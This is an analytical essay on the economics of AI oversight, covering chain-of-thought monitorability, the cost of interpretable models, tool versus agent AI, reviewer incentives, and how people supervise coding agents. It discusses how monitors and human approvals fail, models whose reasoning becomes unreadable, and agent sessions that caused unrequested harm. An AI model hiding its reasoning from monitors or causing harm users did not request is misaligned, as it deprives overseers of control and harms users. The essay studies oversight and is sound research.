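The value of paying for reasoning text depends on whether someone can use it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person could follow the reasoning, as a minimum estimate of how well any observer could. Reasoning can pass this test even if it isn't what led to the answer, so its role in producing the answer needs a separate check. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a full reasoning trace accepted just as many wrong answers as people who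 saw none.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers regularly publish evidence on five conditions for useful monitoring. One is that reading a model's reasoning reveals more than watching its actions alone. If that advantage shrinks, a company gives up just as much to keep the reasoning readable but learns less from it. OpenAI considers readable reasoning useful today but calls relying on it fully "brittle", since it may stop being informative over time.

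### Does the cost grow with the model?

For a developer planning much larger models, the amount of extra compute that interpretability requires today matters less than how that amount changes with scale. Suppose an interpretable model at 10²⁰ operations needs 1.3 times as much compute as an ordinary model with the same loss. That multiple might stay fixed, or it might grow in proportion to compute^0.2, an increase of about 58 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute.

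| Compute for the ordinary model | Multiple if fixed | Multiple if growing |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 8.2 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 21 |

A test at 10²⁰ operations cannot show whether the readable model's training cost is a fixed or a growing multiple of the ordinary model's. At 10²⁶ operations, if the ordinary model costs $100 million to train, the readable one costs $130 million with a fixed multiple and about $2.1 billion with a growing one. A company might pay $130 million for a model that its customers can inspect, but it would need an extraordinary reason to pay $2.1 billion.

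Experiments on small models can still provide a clue, because a growing multiple makes the loss fall more slowly. If an ordinary model's loss falls with an exponent of 0.060, as it did for the autoregressive design, this growing multiple would reduce the readable model's exponent to 0.050 (0.060 divided by 1.2). Madsen and colleagues measured 0.070, which is evidence against a growing multiple. But the smallest concept models' handicap pushes the exponent up and could hide a real increase in the multiple. Leaving out the smallest models, or shortening their concept list, would make the test more convincing.

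Whether the cost of interpretability is fixed also depends on the unit. Suppose a readable model's loss is always 0.05 nats higher than that of an ordinary model trained with the same compute. With the same exponent of 0.060, the readable model needs about 32 per cent more compute to reach a loss of 3 nats, and about 52 per cent more to reach 2. The gap in compute grows because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. A claim that the cost is fixed should therefore name the unit, as should any claim about performance.

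Even if the penalty for sparse weights stayed at 100 times for every size of model, it would be worse than any figure in the table. Gao and colleagues have not established how it changes in much larger models, but they already consider it too high for training the most capable ones.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses models that do part of their reasoning in long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly, rather than in words. If such models became clearly more capable than models that reason in words, a developer who insisted on words would give up that extra capability. The gap could grow with each new generation of models, even if readable models did not get any worse.

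## What it costs to keep a person in charge

A system can be interpretable without being controllable, or the reverse, so interpretability and control have separate drawbacks. Making a model interpretable takes more compute or reduces its accuracy, as in sparse language models. Keeping a person in control slows the system down, because it has to wait for approval, and the firm has to pay someone to review the work. It can also rule out good actions that the person would not think of or would refuse to approve. An interpretable model might make each review quicker, but it removes none of the drawbacks of control.

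### Tools against agents

The strictest way to keep a person in charge is to build an AI that never acts. Karnofsky proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012, while helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute wanted to give a future, extremely capable AI the right goal before letting it act. Karnofsky thought this would probably end in disaster and offered Google Maps as a better model. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

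In Karnofsky's outline, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Most software can keep the calculation separate from the action, so Karnofsky expected that developers could build even very powerful AI as a tool.

The essayist Gwern replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose to agents. The economic half of the argument starts from the premise that people want results. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that. An AI that only gives advice leaves the user to do the rest.

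Gwern's next premise is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the whole. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, then even infinitely fast software gives:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ h

If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, better software cannot make the system more than twice as fast. The person's share of the delay grows as the software gets faster. In a job with 60 minutes of machine time and 10 minutes of human approval, approval takes 14 per cent of the total, but that rises to two thirds if the machine time falls to 5 minutes.

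Gwern adds that people contribute less as the AI improves, until they correct fewer errors than they introduce. Chess supports this, but a radiologist who knows something the software doesn't is in a stronger position. Competition also favours whoever removes the person first. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow this, "but the pressure will always be there".

That pressure might not lead to full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should therefore stop improving its system when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the remaining work to people. When they applied this to 420 visual recognition tasks, automation by individual firms made economic sense for only about 11 per cent of the pay for those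 tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

The result changes when one supplier serves the whole economy and spreads its development costs over many customers. Firms that adopt such a system typically automate most of the task. Companies already sell language-model agents this way, so the 11 per cent figure is a poor guide to these agents. The people who do the remaining work are also not necessarily in charge of the machine.

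Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do anything that a tool can. As with Fazelpour's inequality for interpretable models, this holds for the best possible agent, but training might produce a worse one. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

A better reason to let systems act without a person in charge is that they learn faster when they can choose what to try. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that the human games did not contain, and went from professional to superhuman strength. It would have missed much of this improvement if it had made only moves people would recommend.

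However, AlphaGo explored on a simulated board, where a bad move hurt nobody. A company can train a system this way and still require human approval before it accesses a bank account. Karnofsky's proposal also allows a tool to take some safe actions to collect data, and lets people drop review steps that experience has shown to be unnecessary. Gwern's point about intelligence therefore supports giving agents freedom in training much more than in deployment, where the case for agents depends mainly on speed and wages.

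Karnofsky had also heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. The answer was to stop them with security measures, which implies that tools might not outcompete agents on their own.

### High automation with high control

Engineers have often put human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this scale makes designers choose between two things they could have together, and gives each its own axis:

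| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

The camera is the easiest case. It can set the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. These decisions are separate, so neither has to hold up the other. A bad picture does almost no harm, because the photographer can delete it and take another.

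A car is harder to place in the framework because its parts belong in different boxes. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and few drivers want to supervise an automatic gearbox. The framework works less well for driver-assistance systems. Before a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have taken over from Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. Shneiderman argues that the name promised too much and that the design let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. The car offered a lot of both automation and control, but drivers can't use that control well if they have stopped watching the road.

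The Boeing 737 MAX manual did not mention the automatic system involved in two crashes, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. Adding a page to a manual and an hour to a course is much easier than keeping a driver alert through hours in which nothing goes wrong. Treating human control and automation as separate axes does not remove that difficulty.

A coding agent can combine high automation with high human control. The developer sets the goal, approves a plan, limits which files the agent can change and reads the finished code. Between approval and that final reading, the agent might take hundreds of steps alone. Version-control software keeps the old code, so the developer can undo most mistakes. If the developer insists on approving each step, the agent again has to wait for a person. Shneiderman is right that high automation and high control can coexist, but the combination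 adds little delay only when the person and the machine make different decisions and mistakes are easy to reverse.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a reviewer who earns $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to check a piece of AI work. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs $500. The check costs $15, and on average it saves:

error rate × 0.8 × $500

| Error rate | Saving if the firm bears all the harm | Saving if the firm bears half |
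|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $20 |
| 5% | $20 | $10 |
| 3.75% | $15 | $7.50 |
| 2% | $8 | $4 |

When the error rate is 5 per cent, the firm spends $15 per job on checking and avoids $20 in errors. At 2 per cent, the same check would avoid only $8, so the firm should stop checking. Stopping would not be negligent, because unchecked work with a 2 per cent error rate costs $10 per job, while checked work with a 5 per cent error rate costs $20 in review and remaining errors.

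The right-hand column is more worrying. If customers bear half of the harm, a check at a 5 per cent error rate saves the firm only $10, so the firm skips it, and the firm and its customers together lose $5 per job. At this error rate, the firm will check only if it bears at least three quarters of the harm or the law requires a check.

Firms can also make checking cheaper by speeding up each check or by checking fewer jobs. At a 2 per cent error rate, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than eight minutes. If all the errors fall within a recognisable fifth of the jobs, checking only those 20 in every 100 saves the same $800 as checking them all, but costs $300 instead of $1,500. For this reason, Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses.

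### Paying someone to look for rare errors

These sums assume that the reviewer checks the AI's work. An employer usually sees the result but not how carefully it was checked, so a reviewer who approves everything unread will look competent if the AI is rarely wrong. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, showed that it costs more to motivate someone to check an AI system properly as the system becomes more reliable, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

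Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the model. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e, which has a personal cost c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e). The final result is then right with probability:

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

The employer cannot observe e, so pay depends on whether results are right. As a simple case, suppose the reviewer either checks properly and catches 80 per cent of errors, or approves the work unread. Checking takes effort that the reviewer values at $2, and the employer pays a bonus for every right result. Checking raises the chance of a right result by 0.8 × p, so the reviewer will do it only if:

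bonus × 0.8 × p ≥ $2

The reviewer's bonus for a correct result has to be $50 when the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, $125 at 2 per cent and $2,500 at 0.1 per cent. The employer has to pay it on nearly every job, because nearly every result is right whether or not anyone checked. At a 5 per cent error rate, the $50 bonus prevents only $20 of harm, so the employer would refuse to pay it, even though the effort of checking costs the reviewer just $2.

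Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated rules based on accuracy still require the payment to rise as errors become rarer, but they might slow the increase. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the proven minimum payment under these rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 1/p becomes 50 times as large, while its logarithm slightly more than doubles.

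Another assumption of the model is that pay can never be negative. At a 2 per cent error rate, a $125 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same incentive as a $125 bonus, and a careful reviewer would lose only 50 cents per job on average. Few people would sign such a contract, but the fear of losing a good job or a medical licence works in a similar way. The paradox should therefore be worst in anonymous piecework, such as labelling data, and milder in established professions. Knowledge at Wharton, however, doubts that professional norms can sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

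A firm in this position might delay using the AI, use it without a reviewer, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. In the simple case, planting an error in 5 per cent of jobs and paying $50 per catch would make checking worthwhile however rarely the AI fails. The expected bonus is only $2 per job, because the employer no longer pays for results that the AI got right by itself. But the planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. In a hospital or a bank, someone would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient or an account.

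### How people supervise agents

The best measurements come from coding agents, which can ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

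An experiment provides stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

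People caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The 80 per cent catch rate in the review example looks high by comparison. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, a check of work with a 5 per cent error rate would save $3.40 instead of $20.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits from the conclusion. A high catch rate means more when false alarms are rare, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant requests lead people to click without reading, but notes that the check missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands and wants independent confirmation that it resists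 malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

Replacing manual approval with an automated check seems to speed up work. Among business customers who adopted the check, users completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Quality did not obviously suffer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings in both comparisons, so more productive developers or safer projects could explain some of the differences.

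Experienced users let an AI agent run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to 9 per cent, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction. People seem to move from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong, though interrupting is also the only way to stop a bad step once approvals are switched off.

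An AI agent's work can improve while people intervene less often. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent was improving over those months, so the higher success rate may not have resulted from fewer interventions.

Even when developers stop approving individual steps, somebody may still have to read the finished code. Vaughan (2026) describes a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 78.9 per cent of cases, a single developer both reviewed and committed the agent's work. Some code may get no review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests that established projects accepted in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer on 44.3 per cent of them. The sample is small, and a developer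 can read code without registering as its reviewer.

Review may also explain why agents have increased code output much more than the output of finished software. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) summarises a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Autonomous agents produced 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases. Assuming lines of code are a fair measure of speed, these numbers fit Amdahl's law if writing code had been about a fifth of the work behind a release. Hyrax attributes the rest to review, but design and testing also take time, and agents may write longer code than the job needs.

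There is much less evidence about office work. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Across all fields, 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a human in some way. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for simple ones (87 per cent), perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps to approve one by one.

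Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent took 1,000 actions and asked for approval only before the irreversible ones, a person would see about eight requests instead of 1,000. That would remove most of the waiting and might leave people alert enough to read each request. But the system would have to recognise those actions in advance. The 0.8 per cent estimate also comes from a language model that classified each action without seeing the customer's whole system.

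## Whether market incentives favour replacing workers

The fourth premise of the case for augmentation is that markets give companies too little return on reviewers, approvals and readable models, and too much on replacing workers. Figures on how companies use AI can test only part of this claim, because replacing workers is sometimes the best use of everyone's time and money. Showing that companies automate too much also requires explaining why profit is a bad guide to what is worth automating.

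### What people and companies use AI for

The most detailed usage figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into five patterns and counts two as automation: handing over a whole task, such as translating a document, and asking for changes to a finished result. It counts the other three as augmentation: working on a task with Claude over several rounds, asking Claude to check something, and learning about a subject.

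Companies that build Claude into their own software, through an interface called the API, use it to automate tasks more often than people who chat with it do. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 per cent of business use through the API, but about half of use in its chat app. Its January 2026 report put augmentation at just over half of chats, while automation still dominated API traffic.

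For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) studied a week in February and found slightly more augmentation in chats and a sharp fall in automation through the API. Some of that fall may be due to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which had grown to a large share of API traffic and splits each job into many small requests. API requests were still far more likely than chats to be plain instructions. Two automated uses, sales outreach and financial trading, had at least doubled their share in three months.

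The product itself seems to affect how much people delegate. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how many decisions users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in the chat products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when both products ran the same model.

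These figures describe one company's customers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of American workers, which avoids that problem. A more serious problem is that the way someone converses with Claude doesn't show the effect on jobs. A translator who gives Claude whole documents and takes on twice as many clients counts as automating. A manager who works closely with Claude on a report that an assistant used to write counts as augmenting, even though the assistant may be out of work.

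### Fewer jobs for beginners

Payroll records offer more direct evidence of the effect on workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month until June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

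Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's index, people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly to complement their own work, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced staff. We would expect this pattern if it matters for jobs whether AI automates work or augments it.

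Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs.

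SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the wider research, which uses different data and methods, has found a range of results.

Companies' own accounts resemble the American data. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company itself now hires for a smaller share of junior technical positions. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers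 increasingly look for judgement and autonomy. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but others may be heading in the same direction.

AI seems to be helping experienced workers while making it harder for beginners to get hired. That could be harmful without being a market failure, since efficient automation would also reduce hiring for the tasks it takes over. A market failure is more likely in training. Beginners learn by doing simple work, and many later take their skills to another employer. A company that stops hiring them saves the whole cost of training but bears only part of the later shortage of experienced staff.

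### Automating to pay workers less

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that most effort in workplace AI goes into automation, but they call their evidence anecdotal and say no authoritative estimates exist. They also acknowledge that their position is puzzling, because a tool that makes workers more productive should make their employer more money, so companies should want to buy it.

Part of their answer is that managers care about how a company divides its income as well as how much it earns. Economists use "rent" to mean the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a technician earns $40 an hour, could earn $30 elsewhere, and does work that a machine could do for $35. If the employer automates the job, it saves $5 an hour and the technician loses the $10 rent. Together they are $5 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $35 an hour while the technician's time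 is worth only $30 elsewhere.

An employer automates when a machine costs less than the worker's wage. Automation raises total income only when the machine costs less than the worker could earn elsewhere, assuming that pay reflects the value of the worker's time. If the machine's cost falls between the wage and what the worker could earn elsewhere, a company can profit from automation that lowers total income. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Acemoglu and Restrepo found evidence that firms target automation at high-rent tasks, where workers are paid more than they could earn elsewhere, and that this hurts workers' earnings.

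This kind of waste occurs only if the employer cannot negotiate a lower wage. If the technician would accept $34, the employer would do better to keep the technician than to buy the machine, but the technician would still lose $6 an hour. The threat of automation can therefore reduce pay even where no automation happens, an effect that would not appear in usage data or employment figures.

A company in conflict with a union has another reason to automate, because automation makes it less dependent on the union's members. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a study in which companies under scrutiny over labour issues invested in AI automation but not in other information technology. That fits the bargaining explanation, though such companies may simply want fewer workers whose treatment could draw further scrutiny.

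AI can also reduce rents without replacing anyone. Some employers pay well so that staff will work hard without close supervision, and cheap surveillance gives them less reason to pay well. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-centre company in Colombia that uses AI to analyse video from its employees' homes. The software records people as idle if they do not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and it sends managers screenshots of apparent infractions such as eating at the desk.

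### What developers choose to build

Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* explains why automation may appeal to engineers and managers even without a dispute over pay. Engineers can use existing human performance as their target. Managers can put a machine into an existing process one task at a time, whereas a tool that lets people do something new may require the company to redesign the work and retrain its staff. In the trap Brynjolfsson describes, workers also lose political power, and with it the means to demand a different kind of technology.

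If redesigning work pays better, as this argument suggests, some companies should discover this. The companies Anthropic interviewed said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. These companies were already customers, so they may be unusually willing to experiment. Still, their experience suggests that managers can avoid at least the part of the trap that comes from copying existing jobs.

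Acemoglu and colleagues add that leading AI firms have become good at building automation software and selling it to other companies. A product that makes workers more valuable might compete with that business. Start-ups face similar pressure if they build on the leading firms' platforms or hope to sell those firms their technology. Tools for workers may also take years to develop, and some workers may not want to learn new methods.

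None of this would stop a determined competitor forever. The economists accept that unexploited opportunities should eventually attract someone, so their argument depends on existing firms being dominant enough to keep newcomers out. Nobody seems to have counted how many good tools for workers have failed to find investors, though that number would also help in judging the argument.

Their last explanation is that many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence as the field's highest goal. This probably influences which problems researchers choose, but a general model can be used either to augment workers or to replace them. Anthropic's figures for chats and API traffic cover the same family of models, which people use in chats to learn and check their work and companies use through the API to automate tasks. The pursuit of general AI may therefore affect what models will eventually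 be able to do more than how companies use them now.

### Companies that lose one another's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that automation could go too far even if managers wanted only profit and developers built whatever companies asked for, because workers are also consumers. A company that replaces its staff keeps all of the saving, but when those workers spend less, its competitors lose sales too.

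In their model, N identical companies each choose what share of their tasks, α, to automate. Each automated task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ:

ℓ = share of income that workers spend in the industry × share of lost pay that nothing replaces × wage

The companies share the industry's revenue equally, so the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Tasks also become harder to automate as a company goes on, which adds a cost of kα for the next task. A company stops when the saving from one more task equals the cost to itself:

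s = ℓ/N + kα, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the companies wanted to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss of demand:

s = ℓ + kα, which gives α = (s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting the second result from the first gives the amount of over-automation:

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of lost pay, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With k = 1, ten companies each automate 66.5 per cent of their tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their joint profit. The gap grows with the number of companies:

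| Companies | Tasks automated | Profit gained, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 51% |

Competition, which usually pushes companies to serve their customers better, here destroys the gain from automation because it leads each company to ignore more of the damage from falling demand. Knowing this doesn't change a company's best choice, which is to automate whatever the others do. A company that holds back alone still loses sales as demand falls, and it gives up its own savings from automation.

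The result depends heavily on how much people earn after losing their jobs. If they quickly recover 90 per cent of their pay, ℓ falls to 0.05 and ten companies over-automate by only 4.5 percentage points. If they move to better-paid work, companies automate too little, because each one captures only part of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since displaced workers in the past have suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

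The baseline also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Even if they spend half of their profits there, ten companies in the example still automate about 64 per cent of tasks. Falling wages, new competitors and more productive AI do not remove the gap in the model either. More productive AI widens it, because each company hopes to take customers from the others and none succeeds.

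A more serious doubt is that the model counts companies' lower revenue as a loss but omits the benefit to customers of lower prices. In the baseline, companies produce exactly as much after automating as before, so weaker demand lowers their prices. The model also has only one industry. The economists argue that this understates the problem, since people who lose their jobs cut their spending everywhere. But owners may spend their extra profits in other industries, which a fuller model would also have to include.

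The theory predicts that over-automation will be worst in industries with many small competitors, and that profits there will fall as layoffs rise. Ordinary cost-cutting, by contrast, should raise profits, at least at first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to test this, which is consistent with the American payroll data. They have identified a way markets could fail but have not shown that it is happening.

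### When keeping a team depends on what others do

A related model, in *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), gives workers better prospects. It describes a region of service firms, such as law practices and architects' offices, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep its whole team working with the AI or let the AI take over much of the team's work. A firm that keeps its team provides a better service and charges more for it, so AI fees take up a smaller share of its sales. But a firm has to pay salaries whether or not clients come, while it pays AI fees only for the work it does.

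A team is therefore worth keeping only if the market is big enough:

extra share of sales kept with a team × sales > payroll saved by automating

Sales depend in turn on what other firms do, because local workers spend part of their wages on local services, whereas AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere. For example, suppose a full team costs $4 million a year and automating cuts that to $1 million. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales with a team and 60 cents without one. Outside clients bring each firm $14 million, and workers spend half their wages on local services. Average sales are then $16 million if every firm keeps its team and $14.5 million if every firm automates. One firm's yearly profit would be:

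| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $8.8 million | $7.6 million |
| This firm automates | $8.6 million | $7.7 million |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so it is stable for all of them to keep their teams or for all of them to automate. Every firm earns $1.1 million more when they all keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilds its team alone in an automated region loses $100,000 a year. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, automating pays regardless of what competitors do, so the only stable outcome is for every firm to automate.

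Small improvements in AI can change which choice is more profitable. With these numbers, keeping a team pays as long as more than a third of firms do so. If better AI lets automated firms keep 61 cents of each dollar instead of 60, the threshold rises to 86 per cent. At 62 cents, automating pays whatever the others do. Expectations also matter because rebuilding a team takes time. From the same starting point, firms may automate if they expect the local market to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow.

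Two stable outcomes exist only if clients pay enough extra for a team's work, local workers' spending matters to local firms, and people who lose their jobs don't quickly find equally paid work nearby. If wages fall easily when firms automate, teams become cheaper to rebuild, so the range of conditions with two outcomes shrinks. The model also treats AI fees as money that leaves the region, which is reasonable for most cities but less so for a large country with its own AI industry, where some of the fees would return as spending.

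Local ownership also has different effects in the two models. In the first, over-automation shrinks when owners spend more of their profits locally. In the second, local ownership can widen the range of conditions in which a region could get stuck with automated firms, because the fees leave the region no matter who owns the business. The remedy is a lasting tax on automation in the first model and a temporary transfer between firms in the second. Neither paper tests its model on real companies, so choosing between them depends on which model's assumptions better describe a particular industry.

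### Why interpretability may sell for too little

These explanations all concern replacing workers. Companies might also neglect interpretability, for different reasons, even if they did not want to replace anyone.

Buyers can see a model's accuracy more easily than how well people will understand it. A supplier can advertise a benchmark score, but no equally familiar score exists for how often a bank's staff will notice when the model is wrong. A hospital might have to try two systems for months to discover that the one with the lower score leads to better decisions. Developers competing for customers will therefore tend to focus on improving benchmark scores.

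Faithful explanations have a worse problem, because users often can't recognise them, as Palod and colleagues' experiment suggested. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what happens to markets when buyers can't judge quality.

Suppose a faithful explanation of an AI's output is worth $15 a month to a customer and costs $10 to provide, while one that only sounds right costs $1 and is worth nothing. If half the products on sale give faithful explanations and buyers can't tell which, a buyer who values the average will pay at most $7.50. That is less than a faithful explanation costs to provide, so suppliers of faithful explanations leave the market, even though customers would have paid enough if they could identify them. An independent test of faithfulness could solve this, if buyers trusted the tester.

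Another reason is that some of the harm from an opaque model's mistakes is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the firm. Suppose that for every 1,000 loan applications, a readable model would help a bank's staff find and correct five mistaken refusals. Each refusal costs the applicant $2,000 in more expensive borrowing elsewhere and costs the bank $300 in lost profit. The readable model would prevent $11,500 of losses, but only $1,500 of that would be the bank's. If it costs the bank $4,000 more than an opaque model, the bank will choose the opaque one, even though the readable model's benefits are almost three times its extra cost.

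Rudin makes a similar complaint about secret scores such as COMPAS. The company that sells such a model profits from it but is not necessarily held responsible for individual mistakes, while a defendant may spend longer in jail because of one. Secrecy also protects the product, because a company would struggle to charge courts for a list of three rules that anyone could copy.

Lessons from a readable model spread as easily as the model itself. When the pneumonia researchers found that their records made asthma look protective, they gave a useful warning to every hospital with similar records. A hospital that paid for a readable model would receive nothing from other hospitals for such a discovery, so it has too little reason to look for one.

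However, low demand for explanations does not prove that the market underprices them. In experiments, explanations often failed to improve decisions, so a buyer who refuses to pay for them may be right. The case for underpricing is strongest where someone needs to judge the model itself and the people it harms are not its customers, as in lending and criminal justice. The case is weak for a programmer who chooses a coding assistant, can run the code, and has to fix whatever goes wrong.

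### Where markets already reward keeping people

Even a company that cares only about cost may not want to automate everything. In Li and colleagues' model, the cost of accuracy rises, which can make it cheaper to automate only part of the work. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on staff who inspect photographs for defects, and more accurate software would leave them less work. The last column assumes that ten such companies share the cost of the software equally.

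| Work left to people | Cost of software | Cost of staff | Total for one company | Total for each of ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 40% | $10,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | $81,000 |
| 20% | $25,000 | $40,000 | $65,000 | $42,500 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $26,000 |
| 5% | $140,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 | $24,000 |

Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate the software would have to be. They find that a company on its own should stop automating when people still do a fifth of the work, while ten companies together should continue until people do a twentieth. They also find that people keep more of the work in complex tasks with many parts.

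This is a good reply to the claim that cost-cutting must end in full automation, but a weaker one to the worry about workers. Most AI models now serve many companies at once, as in the last column. The workers who remain, like the operators Licklider described, do whatever the software could not do cheaply, which may or may not use their skills.

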